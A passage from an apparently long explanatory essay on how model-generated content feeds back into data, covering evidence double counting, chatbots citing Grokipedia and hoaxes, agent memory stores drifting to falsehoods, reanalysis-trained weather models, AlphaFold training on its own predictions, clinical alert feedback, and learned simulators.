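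A reader who knows which reports share a source can correct for the overlap by counting that source only once. Suppose Anna's visit to a restaurant favours "this restaurant is good" by 4 to 1. Ben reads her review, has a visit that favours it by 3 to 1, and reports a combined 12 to 1. Carla also reads Anna's review, has a visit that favours it by 2 to 1, and reports 8 to 1. Multiplying Ben's and Carla's reports gives 96 to 1, which counts Anna's visit twice. Dividing by 4 removes the duplicate and gives 24 to 1, the correct combined odds from the three visits.

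This works only for someone who can see Anna's review. In a seven-step example in *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (2015), the last participant combines two recent estimates and removes an early one that had already reached it by other routes. Without a direct link to that early estimate, the participant could not remove it exactly. On the web, a claim often first appears in a chat that nobody else can read.

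When the dependence is unknown, one can still choose a rule that never counts the same evidence twice. Instead of multiplying the three factors of 4, the reader raises each to the power of one third and multiplies the results, which gives 4 again and a probability of 0.50. That is right if the reports are copies and far too cautious if they are independent. A similar rule for measurements, covariance intersection, is common in sensor fusion. If two readings have errors of variance v and correlation ρ, their average has an error variance of

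v(1 + ρ)/2

The average of two readings, each with variance v, has variance v/2 if the readings are independent and v if one is a copy of the other. Covariance intersection assumes the worst case and uses v, which prevents false precision when the readings are copies but loses the real gain in precision when they are independent.

### Whether language models notice copies

*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites a test called GroupQA in which several paraphrases of one argument could outweigh documents that offered distinct support. But most of the models in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) didn't treat repeated messages as new, so they seem somewhat sensitive to whether messages share an origin. They also weighted messages by their claimed source, even when nothing in the conversation confirmed that source.

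The same paper warns that three agents built on one model family, or searching one collection of documents, may provide much less independent information than the number of messages suggests. If the errors of N estimates all have correlation ρ with one another, the estimates are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, ten agents are equivalent to about 2.7 independent agents, and adding more can never raise that figure above about 3.3.

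The simplest fix is to tell the model which documents share a source. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), which compares models' answers with exact Bayesian ones, observed that this instruction can also weaken evidence that is not a copy. Earlier work it cites put this side effect at 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds, which is at most about three percentage points for an evenly balanced claim. That seems acceptable if the instruction removes most of the double counting. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* proposes grouping records by source before the model sees them, so that correct weighting doesn't depend on how a particular model responds to instructions.

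Both remedies assume that someone knows which documents are copies. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) studies this problem in news, where many stories reuse text from agencies and press releases. Newsrooms have long asked for two independent sources. A common way to find rewrites is to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group texts whose numbers are close. But independent reports of an event had embeddings nearly as close to the original story's as rewrites did, so removing copies this way would also discard real confirmation. The paper instead compares the names and quotations in each story, which is sensible because a reporter who was there will usually have spoken to different people.

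### Claims that came back through search

Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, the model of Elon Musk's company xAI, is a much larger case than Griffin's blog. It had 885,279 articles the day after its launch in October 2025 (Fortune, 2025), and many of them cited Wikipedia. Three months later, The Guardian asked ChatGPT more than a dozen questions, and the answers cited Grokipedia nine times. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT cites Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source multiple times* reports that the results included a debunked claim about the historian Richard Evans's work as an expert witness. Anthropic's Claude also cited Grokipedia, on subjects such as Scottish ales.

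These answers show one model's text reappearing in another's output, though Grok may have taken the claim about Evans from an older page rather than inventing it.

Estimates of how often AI systems cite Grokipedia come from marketing firms and differ widely. Ahrefs found Grokipedia in more than 263,000 of 13.6 million ChatGPT responses, or about 2 percent, and English Wikipedia in nearly 2.9 million, according to The News International's *ChatGPT and Google Gemini increasingly cite Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*. Another firm, Profound, estimated that Grokipedia made up 0.01 to 0.02 percent of ChatGPT's daily citations. One response can contain several citations, but hardly a hundred, so the two firms probably looked at very different questions. Other products rarely cited Grokipedia. Ahrefs found it in about 8,600 Gemini answers and two Perplexity answers, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s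 Grokipedia begins surfacing in AI citations, raising accuracy concerns*. In a newer count, reported in Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), Ahrefs found 356,200 AI citations for Grokipedia and 24.9 million for Wikipedia.

So Grokipedia is a minor source overall, but chatbots tend to cite it on obscure subjects, where few other pages exist to contradict it. Errors in it may also last. In August 2026 Techdirt, the blog where Masnick and Moody write, reported a Lawfare finding that Grokipedia had practically stopped accepting corrections in April. Its SpaceX page still left out the company's June stock-market listing.

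Two hoaxes test only the second half of the loop, in which AI systems repeat published false claims, because people wrote the false text. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, Google's AI products and ChatGPT repeated it, while Claude did not. No company retrains a chatbot that quickly on a single web page, so the chatbots must have found the claim through search.

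It is less clear how chatbots picked up bixonimania, a disease invented by the researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström. Her team published two blog posts and two preprints about it in early 2024, according to Smithsonian Magazine, and chatbots later presented the disease as real. The newsletter aicentral blames training data, but a chatbot with a search tool could have found the preprints directly. A paper in the medical journal Cureus also cited the preprints, and the journal retracted it only after Nature asked about it.

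### Claims that may have come back through training

Claims are harder to trace through training because developers rarely publish their data. The best-known example is "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that doesn't exist. A Russian chemist flagged the phrase in published papers in November 2022. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for research fraud, then suggested that it came from a 1959 article printed in two columns (Retraction Watch, 2025). He suggested that faulty scanning had joined words from neighbouring columns. Most of the papers he found had authors from Iran, where a translation error may have spread the phrase. Mind Matters' *A brand new type of glitch* gives a total of 22 papers.

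Language models now produce the phrase too. Researchers at the Queensland University of Technology call it a digital fossil, and Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* reports that they think such terms enter models through large datasets like Common Crawl. This is good evidence that a nonsense term can pass from papers into models, but it isn't evidence that a model coined the phrase. The earliest papers containing it appeared before chatbots were in wide use. Some later authors may well have got the phrase from a model, but nobody has shown which.

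The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, points out that using a keyword filter to remove the term would also delete articles that explain the mistake. Publishers also responded inconsistently, and Elsevier tried to justify the term before issuing a correction.

Small-language Wikipedias are a more worrying case, though the evidence is weaker. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) reports that volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40 to 60 percent of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine's own audit of the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, found machine-translated portions in more than two thirds of pages longer than several sentences. Wikipedia can be a large part of the online text in such a language, so a translation model trained on it would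 pick up errors from earlier machine translations, with little other text to correct them. It is suspected, but not proven, that a particular model got worse this way.

Developers can filter out much of this text. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues ran every non-English edition through the kind of filter that developers normally use on raw web pages. It removed a large share of the text, including many articles that bots had written from templates. For a small language, that leaves cleaner data but even less of it. Larger editions seem to have changed much less, and *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* estimates the influence of language models at about 1 percent in certain categories of article.

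### Do search systems prefer machine-written text?

How likely a claim is to return also depends on how search tools rank pages. Many use a dense retriever, a model that turns the question and every passage into embeddings and returns the passages closest to the question. Dai and colleagues reported in 2024 that these retrievers ranked machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, an effect they named source bias. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) notes that other groups have since found similar preferences for generated images and videos.

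Researchers have offered several explanations for why retrievers rank machine-written text higher. Retrievers and language models have similar architectures, so their representations may match. Retrievers may also rank text with low perplexity higher, and machine-written text usually has low perplexity. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives evidence for a third cause, the training examples. If the passages that people mark as relevant to a question differ in surface style from the rest, the retriever can learn that style as a shortcut and rank machine-written text higher when it has the same style.

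If the training examples cause source bias, the bias should differ between retrievers trained on different examples, and some may not have it at all. Even a retriever without this bias can cause double counting, because near-identical copies have nearly identical embeddings and tend to be retrieved together.

### An agent's notes to itself

This loop can also form inside one system. Many agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task in steps, save notes and look them up later. A wrong note can then become evidence for the next note, without any website or second model. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how this develops.

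The researchers gave an agent ten records about an invented company. In the main experiment, one record contained the true value of a figure and nine contained a version with one digit changed. At each step, the program drew eight records at random, asked the model for the figure and added its answer to the records. The prompt included no warning that records might be wrong, and the program never deleted any. After 150 steps, there were 160 records. The researchers ran this 44 times with each of five models.

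Of the 220 runs, 173 ended with a mostly false store, often with only one or two true records left, and 39 ended with less than about 31 percent false. Only 8 runs, or 3.6 percent, finished in between, so almost no run ended near the average, as in the Gaussian chain.

Two runs with Google's Gemma 3 27B began similarly but ended very differently. In both, seven of the first eight records drawn were false. In one run, the model still answered with the true figure and went on to write it 148 times out of 150, and 7 percent of the records were false at the end. In the other, it repeated the false figure at the first step and never wrote the true one.

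Chen and colleagues attribute the absence of runs that end in the middle to the models' tendency to copy a falsehood more readily when more of the retrieved records contain it. When they replaced the model with a random draw that had a fixed 30 percent chance of giving a false answer, 113 of 300 runs ended in the middle. Simulations that used only each model's measured copying rates came close to its real results. The researchers can't explain why the direction after two steps already predicted the outcome in 12 of the first 15 runs. The explanations they proposed failed when they tested them.

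Even when only one of the ten original records was false, 10 of 20 runs by one model still ended mostly false. This is the same double counting, because every answer based on the false record adds another copy of it. An agent that traced each note back to the original ten records would count nine true records and one false one. In the main experiment, it would count nine false records and one true one, so tracing removes the amplification but not the original error.

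The invented company also made the task harder than many real ones, because the model had no other information about it. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 36 real places and their capitals. When every retrieved record named the wrong capital, the models repeated the error 71 percent of the time for the facts they had learned least well and 41 percent for those they had learned best, compared with 100 percent for the invented facts.

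Checking some answers against the truth works much better early than late. The researchers replaced 15 of the 150 answers with true records, at different times:

| When the true records arrived | Runs that ended mostly false |
|---|---|
| At the start | 20% |
| Spread evenly | 33% |
| At the end | 40% |
| Never | 47% |

Adding 15 true records to the first ten lowers the false share from 90 percent to 36 percent, while adding them to a store of 145 leaves it at 91 percent of its previous value. These percentages come from only 15 runs each, but the schedules ranked in the same order in a repeat with 220 runs per schedule.

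Two other safeguards did poorly. A gate that admitted only answers that matched the majority helped when the store began mostly true, but when it began mostly false, the gate blocked corrections and every model ended above 99 percent false. Labels showing where each record came from made no difference unless they happened to correlate with accuracy, and the agent's own notes were as reliable as what it had read.

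How the agent looks up records strongly affects whether its store ends up mostly false. When it retrieved the records most similar to the question instead of drawing them at random, the share of runs that ended mostly false fell from 53 to 3 percent for stores that began 10 percent false, but rose to 100 percent for stores that began 90 percent false. The similarity ranking returned the same eight records at nearly every step, so the store moved further toward whichever kind of record, true or false, was in the majority at the start.

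A store of mostly false records may still contain the right answer. With 90 percent of records false, a single draw gave the true figure 13 to 23 percent of the time, while at least one of eight draws gave it 63 to 75 percent of the time. Recovering the answer would take a verifier that can identify it among the draws, which the agent's own majority vote can't do. Recovery also depends on the program never deleting anything. Agents that overwrite old notes can remove errors, but they can also lose the last true record.

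## Scientific and medical records that contain model output

Weather, proteins and patients exist whether or not anyone records them, unlike the invented company in the agent's notes, and scientists can often compare a prediction with a later measurement. They have mixed predictions into their records for decades, often with good results. How well this works depends on how much of the record came from observation and, in medicine, on whether the prediction changed what happened to the patient.

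### A weather record that is part forecast

Stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites leave much of the atmosphere unmeasured at any moment. A reanalysis fills the gaps by combining past observations with short forecasts from a physical model, a procedure called data assimilation. Most machine-learned forecasters train on ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (2023) explains that ERA5 is attractive because it runs without a break from 1940 to the present and covers the globe on a grid of about 28 kilometres.

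For a single quantity, such as the temperature at one place, one step of assimilation is

analysis = forecast + K × (observation − forecast)

K = B/(B + R)

where B is the variance of the forecast's error and R is the variance of the observation's error. A precise observation pulls the record close to itself. Where no observation has any bearing on the quantity, K is zero and the record is simply the forecast.

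Each analysis becomes the starting point of the next forecast, so in a reanalysis a model repeatedly takes in its own output. ERA5 works in 12-hour windows, of which there have been more than 60,000 since 1940. Random errors don't accumulate, because new observations arrive in every window. If each forecast adds 1 to the error variance and each window brings one observation with an error variance of 1, the variance of the analysis error soon settles at about 0.62, lower than the observation's. Without observations, it would rise by 1 in every window, and the error would accumulate like the drift of the mean in the Gaussian chain.

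Systematic errors are harder to remove. If each forecast in this example also makes the air one degree too warm, the record stays about 0.6 degrees too warm indefinitely, because each analysis removes only part of the error before the next forecast adds more.

ERA5 takes in more than 10 million observations a day, which constrain the large-scale patterns of pressure, temperature and wind fairly well, at least where instruments are dense. Its rainfall, however, comes mostly from the physical model's parameterizations, which are approximate formulas for processes too small for the grid, such as the rising air inside a storm cloud. *GraphCast Skill and Systematic Biases in Indian Summer Monsoon Forecasts* (2026) uses satellite rainfall as an independent check on forecasts because ERA5 doesn't assimilate it. Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, note that ERA5 gets some information about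 rain from microwave soundings but assimilates no precipitation data from India.

*Do Climate Models Need Microphysical and Convective Parameterizations* (2026) suggests that ERA5's rainfall record adds little to its other fields. A learned model could reproduce essentially the same rain on a one-degree grid from just 13 of those fields. A student trained on ERA5's rain is therefore in much the same position as the one that learned valley temperatures from a formula applied to the slopes.

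### Forecasters that inherit the drizzle

ERA5 shows rain in the tropics about twice as often as several satellite records do, and often at the wrong time of day. It also underestimates the rain from large tropical storm systems, which bring more than half of all tropical rain, by 25 to 34 percent. Schmitt, Delorme and colleagues (2026) collect these findings in *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model* and argue that AI weather models trained on ERA5 inherit its faults, predicting too much drizzle and too few downpours.

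Gupta and colleagues looked for this in India by comparing rain forecasts from three learned systems, GraphCast, GenCast and ECMWF's AIFS, with ERA5 and with rain gauges. The distribution of forecast rain closely matched ERA5's. Compared with the 2024 gauge readings, though, the models predicted too much weak rain and too little moderate and heavy rain. Gupta and colleagues suspect the gauges missed some rain, which may explain why the models seemed to predict slightly too much rain overall.

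The same study tested seven learned forecasters on surface temperature and wind. Their errors were 15 to 45 percent larger against 458 Indian weather stations than against ERA5. Some of this gap would remain even for a perfect forecast, because a station measures one spot and the forecast describes a whole grid cell. But the gap reached about a factor of two at 15 days. If the mismatch in scale were the only cause, the relative gap should shrink in longer forecasts, because forecast errors grow with time and the mismatch does not. This suggests that the models had also learned something particular to ERA5. Six of the seven models had their smallest errors against ERA5. The exception, Aurora, was trained on a mixture of sources and had its smallest errors against one of them, ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts. A developer who tests a model only on the reanalysis it learned from will therefore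 overestimate its accuracy.

The missing downpours come partly from the training data and partly from the loss function. A model that minimises squared error scores badly if it puts a storm in slightly the wrong place, so it learns to spread the rain thinly over a wide area. To isolate the effect of the data, Schmitt and colleagues retrained AIFS with the same architecture, loss and atmospheric inputs, but replaced ERA5's rain with IMERG, a satellite-based product from NASA. They called the retrained model Laxmi.

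Laxmi produced rain above 50 millimetres a day 68 percent as often as IMERG recorded it. AIFS and IFS, ECMWF's physical model, both produced it about 30 percent as often. Their similarity is consistent with AIFS inheriting the shortfall from IFS through ERA5, which is built on a version of IFS. Laxmi also predicted 33 percent less excess drizzle, and its overall error for rain was 19 percent lower than that of AIFS on the first day but only 3 percent lower by day 10. It never produced rain above 300 millimetres a day, while IFS did so about a tenth as often as IMERG recorded it. Among ten storms that struck India, IFS gave the best forecast of rain above 250 millimetres in five and Laxmi in the other five.

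Schmitt and colleagues scored every model against IMERG, the product that Laxmi had trained on, so Laxmi may have done better partly for the same reason that other models do better when scored against ERA5. IMERG is also an estimate that software derives from satellite signals, and it has its own biases. Some independent evidence supports preferring it. *Do Climate Models Need Microphysical and Convective Parameterizations* compared several records with Stage IV, a US rainfall dataset based on radar and gauges. IMERG agreed with Stage IV best, followed by a learned model trained on IMERG, and ERA5 came last. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) reports that IMERG is reliable over most of India but less certain over mountains.

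### Training on the observations themselves

Some groups have gone further than replacing one variable and trained forecasting models without any reanalysis data. ECMWF's GraphDOP learns from satellite radiances (the raw intensities a satellite measures) and from instruments on the ground and in the air. According to *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025), it can then predict what an instrument would read at any place and time. This gives it the complete coverage of a reanalysis, but nobody can check its predictions for places without instruments.

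Training directly on observations could also use data that reanalyses leave out. *OMG-HD* (2024) cites an estimate that ECMWF's assimilation uses only 5 to 10 percent of the available satellite data. But a model trained this way doesn't have the physics of air movement built in, as a physical model does, and has to learn it from scattered readings.

So far, forecasting without reanalysis seems to be considerably less accurate. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026), from Microsoft, says that systems driven entirely by observations still lag well behind operational physical models, whereas those trained on reanalysis have overtaken them. It presents ObsCast as the first regional system to learn only from observations and compete with operational forecasts at high resolution. That is hard to reconcile with *OMG-HD*, which had already claimed to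 beat the main high-resolution model for the United States using only observations. Both claims come from the systems' own developers and concern single regions, so they are weak evidence about global forecasting.

A system that reads raw observations may still have learned from a reanalysis. *HealDA* (2026) describes a model that turns a few hours of observations into a map of the atmosphere. The model was trained to match the ERA5 reanalysis, so it can inherit ERA5's errors, just as a forecasting model trained on ERA5 can. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) describes a model trained against both reanalysis and raw observations. The reanalysis keeps the forecast physically consistent everywhere, and the observations correct it where they exist. This seems the most sensible approach for now, although it can't do much for a variable like rain unless the observations include rain measurements.

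### AlphaFold's training on its own predictions

A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into a particular shape. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. As a result, the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimental structures, covers only about 100,000 distinct proteins, while biologists know billions of amino acid sequences. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) used some of those sequences to produce more training data.

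DeepMind first trained a version of AlphaFold 2 on the Protein Data Bank (PDB), used it to predict structures for 355,993 sequences, and kept the high-confidence predictions. It then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75 percent of the examples from those predictions and 25 percent from the PDB. The new network was considerably more accurate than one trained on the PDB alone.

The generated examples, three quarters of the total, did no damage, probably for several reasons. The procedure had only one round, and the experimental structures stayed in the mix. The sequences were also real and new to the network. For each sequence, the teacher received the full set of related sequences from other organisms, which reveal a lot about a protein's shape, while the student received only a sample. The student therefore had to reach the teacher's answer from less evidence, which is harder than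 copying it.

The confidence filter was also based on observation, unlike the judge model that Li and colleagues retrained on its own verdicts. AlphaFold gives each part of a prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which it learned to assign by comparing its predictions with experimental structures. Jumper and colleagues checked the score on 10,795 protein chains released after the training cutoff and found a correlation of 0.76 with actual accuracy.

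A strict filter discards many predicted structures, and not at random. The developers of *NeoaPred*, a tool for cancer immunology, used the same method and kept 7,860 of 48,930 predicted structures after requiring a pLDDT of at least 92. *Ablating Design Choices for Protein Ensemble Generators Across Structural Regimes* (2026) acknowledges that a cutoff of 90 left its training data short of partially ordered regions, which have some structure but no single fixed shape. A model trained on the remaining structures will have few examples of the kinds of protein that the original model had difficulty predicting.

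### How AlphaFold 3 learned to leave regions unfolded

Some parts of proteins are disordered, meaning they never settle into a stable shape. Experiments often can't resolve them, so many Protein Data Bank entries have gaps there. Abramson, Adler and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3, a diffusion model, tended to fill these regions with plausible, compact structure that doesn't exist (*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, 2024).

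They remedied this by adding predictions from an earlier model, AlphaFold-Multimer 2.3, to the training data. The earlier model shows disordered regions as long, loose ribbons, and AlphaFold 3 mostly did the same after training on these predictions. The ribbons aren't accurate either, since a disordered region has no single shape. But readers recognise them as a sign that the structure is unknown, whereas a compact fold looks like a finding. The generated data corrected a fault that gaps in the real data had allowed. Abramson and colleagues confirmed that this worked by testing the model on a separate benchmark of disordered proteins. They report that the invented structure became much rarer but didn't disappear, and that the model usually gives it very low confidence.

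The protein cereblon is open when unbound and closed when bound to a drug molecule, but AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed form in both cases. A model trained only on such predictions could not learn that the open form exists.

### Learning from databases of predicted structures

The AlphaFold Protein Structure Database now holds predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and many later models train on it. Tan, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFold Database Debiasing for Robust Inverse Folding*, tested what this does to inverse folding, the task of finding an amino acid sequence that will fold into a given shape. They collected about 20,000 proteins with both an experimental structure and a confident prediction. The two versions differed by only about 0.2 ångströms on average, about a seventh of the width of a carbon atom. They trained the same models on each version and tested them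 all on experimental structures. These are the percentages of amino acids that the models got right on one test set:

| Model | Trained on experimental structures | Trained on predictions | Trained on corrected predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| StructGNN | 32.6 | 26.0 | 30.0 |
| GraphTrans | 32.8 | 27.1 | 30.6 |
| GVP | 34.8 | 24.4 | 31.2 |
| ProteinMPNN | 42.3 | 26.5 | 35.2 |
| PiFold | 43.7 | 17.7 | 35.4 |

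Of the five models, PiFold did best on experimental structures when the models were trained on experimental structures, and worst when they were trained on AlphaFold's predictions. A developer who compared the models only after training them on predictions would have rejected the best one. Tan and colleagues suggest that stronger models are better at picking up small regularities in AlphaFold's output. The predicted structures have more uniform bond lengths and angles than the experimental ones, and a model that comes to rely on this uniformity does badly on structures without it.

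All the predictions had passed a confidence filter (pLDDT above 70), which removes structures that are probably wrong but can't remove a slight bias that every prediction shares. Some of the extra variation in the experimental structures comes from the experiments themselves, so the predictions may be closer to real proteins than the gap suggests.

To correct the predictions, Tan and colleagues displaced some atoms in experimental structures and trained a small network to restore them to realistic positions. Running the AlphaFold structures through this network recovered 55 to 68 percent of the lost accuracy. The network learned from experimental structures, so the correction indirectly adds observations to the data.

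Predicted structures do much less harm, and often help, when experimental ones remain in the training data or when the task doesn't depend on fine geometry. The inverse folding model ESM-IF added nearly 12 million predicted structures to its training data and performed very well, although *Progressive Multi-Modality Learning for Inverse Protein Folding* (2023) notes that the improvement didn't extend to short or single chains. Most of the models in *SimpleFold* (2025) were trained on 2 million structures, of which about 160,000, or about 8 percent, came from experiments. *Predicting Structural Susceptibility of Proteins to Proteolytic Processing* reports that adding AlphaFold structures improved a tool that predicts where enzymes will cut a protein.

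Stricter filtering of model output doesn't always improve the models trained on it. *Consistent Synthetic Sequences Unlock Structural Diversity* (2025) trained a protein generator on AlphaFold structures. Keeping only designable structures, meaning those that some sequence should fold into, didn't help, even though the goal was to generate designable proteins. The generator improved when one model wrote new sequences for the structures and another refolded them, so that each sequence matched its structure. But researchers usually use a prediction model to judge designability, so this is better evidence that the data became consistent than that the proteins would fold as intended in a laboratory.

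### When a prediction changes the outcome

Later measurements can fairly test a weather forecast or a predicted protein structure, because the prediction doesn't change what is measured. A patient's outcome is a less fair test of a prediction that the patient will die, because doctors try to prevent the death. *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence* (2026) reports that several hospitals already use AI systems that warn staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate. If these systems work, more of the patients they flag will survive, and the hospitals' records will show this.

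Suppose an intensive care unit admits 1,000 patients a year. Of these, 200 have test results that mean a 40 percent risk of death under ordinary care, and the other 800 have a 5 percent risk. A model trained on last year's records learns both figures and alerts staff when the risk is at least 15 percent. The staff treat all 200 flagged patients early, which prevents three quarters of the deaths:

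| | Deaths among the 200 | Deaths among the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary care | 80 (40%) | 40 (5%) |
| With alerts | 20 (10%) | 40 (5%) |

The hospital then retrains the model on the latest year's records. The model learns that the same test results mean a 10 percent risk and issues no alert, so 80 of these patients die the following year. Retraining on that year's records restores the alert. If the hospital always retrains on the latest year, the alert will be off every second year.

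Keeping all the earlier records delays the problem but doesn't solve it. After one year of ordinary care and six years of alerts, the average death rate for these patients is 14.3 percent, and the alert stops. A year without alerts brings the average back above 15 percent, and over the long run the alert is off about one year in six. Old data helps less here than it did with generated text, because the records from years with alerts show the risk with early treatment, while the model has to predict the risk without it.

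In general, the recorded risk is

r = p(1 − ae)

where p is the risk under ordinary care, a is the share of alerts that staff act on, and e is the share of deaths that treatment prevents. In the example, a is 1 and e is 0.75. Nothing in the records is false, and no model wrote any of them, so software that looks for machine-written data would find nothing to remove.

A model's predictions can also change care in ways that make them come true. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (2020) describes a hospital's mortality model whose intended uses included offering palliative care earlier to patients at high risk. During planning, someone asked whether it could also be used to triage patients. If staff gave flagged patients less intensive treatment, more of them might die, and a model retrained on their records would predict an even higher risk of death for similar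 patients.

### The 2023 simulation and what hospitals could record

In 2023, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this feedback in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, using data from 130,000 intensive care admissions at two American health systems. They varied how often clinicians acted on a prediction and how well the treatment worked. In each test, they set the model to catch 90 percent of the patients who would die, then measured its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged. When they retrained a mortality model once after it had been in use, its specificity fell by 9 to 39 percent, so it would raise more false alarms.

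The problem can occur even if a hospital never retrains a model. Vaid and colleagues also found that a mortality model had 8 to 15 percent lower specificity when it was built from records made while a kidney injury model was in use. When they ran the two models at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 percent, because treatment prompted by one changed the outcomes that the other was built to predict.

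These figures depend on assumptions about treatment and adherence that hospitals can rarely check in advance. The study also covered only yes-or-no predictions from tables of patient data. Newer work hasn't settled how large the effect is in practice. *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence* notes that most studies of such models still measure the algorithm's performance rather than patient outcomes or costs.

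Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case, and concluded that hospitals may need to record when they use a model. Medical Xpress (2023) reported that Vaid also called for a system to track the patients whom predictions affect. For retraining, a useful record would include the prediction, whether a clinician saw it, and what treatment followed. Developers could then make treatment one of the model's inputs, or estimate the risk under ordinary care from patients whose treatment didn't change.

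The second option needs caution because staff don't ignore alerts at random. If they mostly skip the flagged patients who look healthiest, those patients will die less often than the rest would have without treatment, and the estimate will be too low. A hospital could avoid this by withholding a random 5 percent of alerts. In the example, that would affect 10 patients a year and lead to about three deaths that the alerts would have prevented. Few hospitals could justify this once they knew that the treatment worked. Records from hospitals that don't use the model could supply the missing figure instead, if their patients and ordinary care are similar enough.

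## Learned simulators and the agents trained inside them

An agent that practises in a learned simulator has no real outcomes to check against during training, because a model predicts the consequences of its actions. If the simulator wrongly predicts that an action will succeed, training makes the agent more likely to take it. A hospital, by contrast, eventually learns what happened to its patients, even if treatment makes the outcomes hard to interpret.

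Developers accept this risk because real practice is slow and expensive. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a robot evaluation in which 2,500 trials took 100 hours of people's time. Language models can also simulate software, websites or people, but the simulators discussed here predict games and physical scenes.

### From Dyna to Dreamer 4

The training data for a learned simulator consists of recorded transitions. Each one contains a state s, the action a that an agent took, the state s′ that followed, and often a reward r, which is a number that measures success. Training adjusts the simulator f̂ to reduce the average of

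‖f̂(s, a) − s′‖²

over the recordings. Another model, r̂, learns to predict the reward. To train a policy, a program starts from some state, lets the policy choose an action, computes the next state with the simulator, and repeats. It then adjusts the policy to raise the total predicted reward of such rollouts,

r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + γ²r̂₂ + …

where the discount γ, a number slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

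The idea goes back to Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990, which *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes as a single loop of real experience, model learning, planning and acting. Dyna alternated between updates on real transitions and on transitions drawn from its model. The agent kept acting in the real environment, so new observations could correct the model.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) applied a much larger system, Dreamer, to the video game Minecraft. Without any human recordings, its agents learned to find diamonds, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes. They still needed up to 100 million steps in the actual game.

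Dreamer 4 did without that practice. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it in three phases. They first trained a simulator to predict compressed video frames from earlier frames and actions. Most of the video did not need a record of the player's actions. They then trained a policy to imitate the recorded players and a reward model to recognise progress on each task. In the last phase, they froze the simulator and improved the policy using only the simulator's rollouts.

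The resulting agent was the first to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after training only on recorded data. Obtaining them takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent used a hundredth as much data as an earlier OpenAI agent. This is good evidence that a policy can learn long tasks from a learned simulator, at least in a game with consistent rules and plentiful recordings.

### How errors grow within a rollout

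Each simulated state becomes the input for the next prediction, so an early mistake affects every later prediction. This differs from the growth of errors across generations of models, because nobody retrains the model between steps.

Suppose that a single prediction is never wrong by more than e. Suppose also that, when the policy runs in the real environment from two slightly different states, the gap between them grows by at most a factor L per step. If dₜ is the gap between the simulated and real states after t steps, then

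dₜ₊₁ ≤ L·dₜ + e

The first term is the existing gap, carried forward by the real dynamics, and the second is the new prediction error. The two states start out equal, so d₁ is at most e, d₂ is at most e(1 + L), and after H steps

d_H ≤ e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

If L is exactly 1, the sum is simply eH. With e = 0.01, the bound gives:

| Sensitivity L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
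|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 |

A ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl has an L below 1, since balls released from slightly different places end up together. Old errors shrink as new ones are added, so the total error levels off. A pencil balanced on its tip has an L above 1, and a more accurate simulator then helps little. When L is 1.1, halving the per-step error e allows only about seven more steps for the same bound on the final error.

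The bound describes the worst case, in which every error has the maximum size and points in the most damaging direction. If the errors are random and independent, their squares add up, as they did for the mean in the Gaussian chain. With L = 1, the typical gap after 50 steps is then about 0.07 instead of 0.5. If the numbers are in metres, the bound of 11.6 is also far larger than any position error a tabletop robot arm could have.

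Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, derive a similar bound for the error in a policy's total reward. They split L into the sensitivity of the environment, L_f, and that of the policy, L_π:

L = L_f(1 + L_π)

A policy that reacts sharply to small differences in what it observes therefore makes the bound worse. The formula doesn't account for reactions that correct mistakes, which is one reason the bound is loose. The bound held in all 525 test cases with known equations, but in the median case it was about 65 times the actual error. In a few cases the actual error came within a fraction of a percent of the bound, so the bound can't be tightened in general.

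Their bound also requires γL to be below 1. Dreamer 4 uses a discount of 0.997, so L would have to be below about 1.003. Many real tasks probably don't meet this condition. When a gripper closes on a cube, for example, a difference of two millimetres can determine whether it lifts the cube or misses it.

### Why accurate prediction may not give good control

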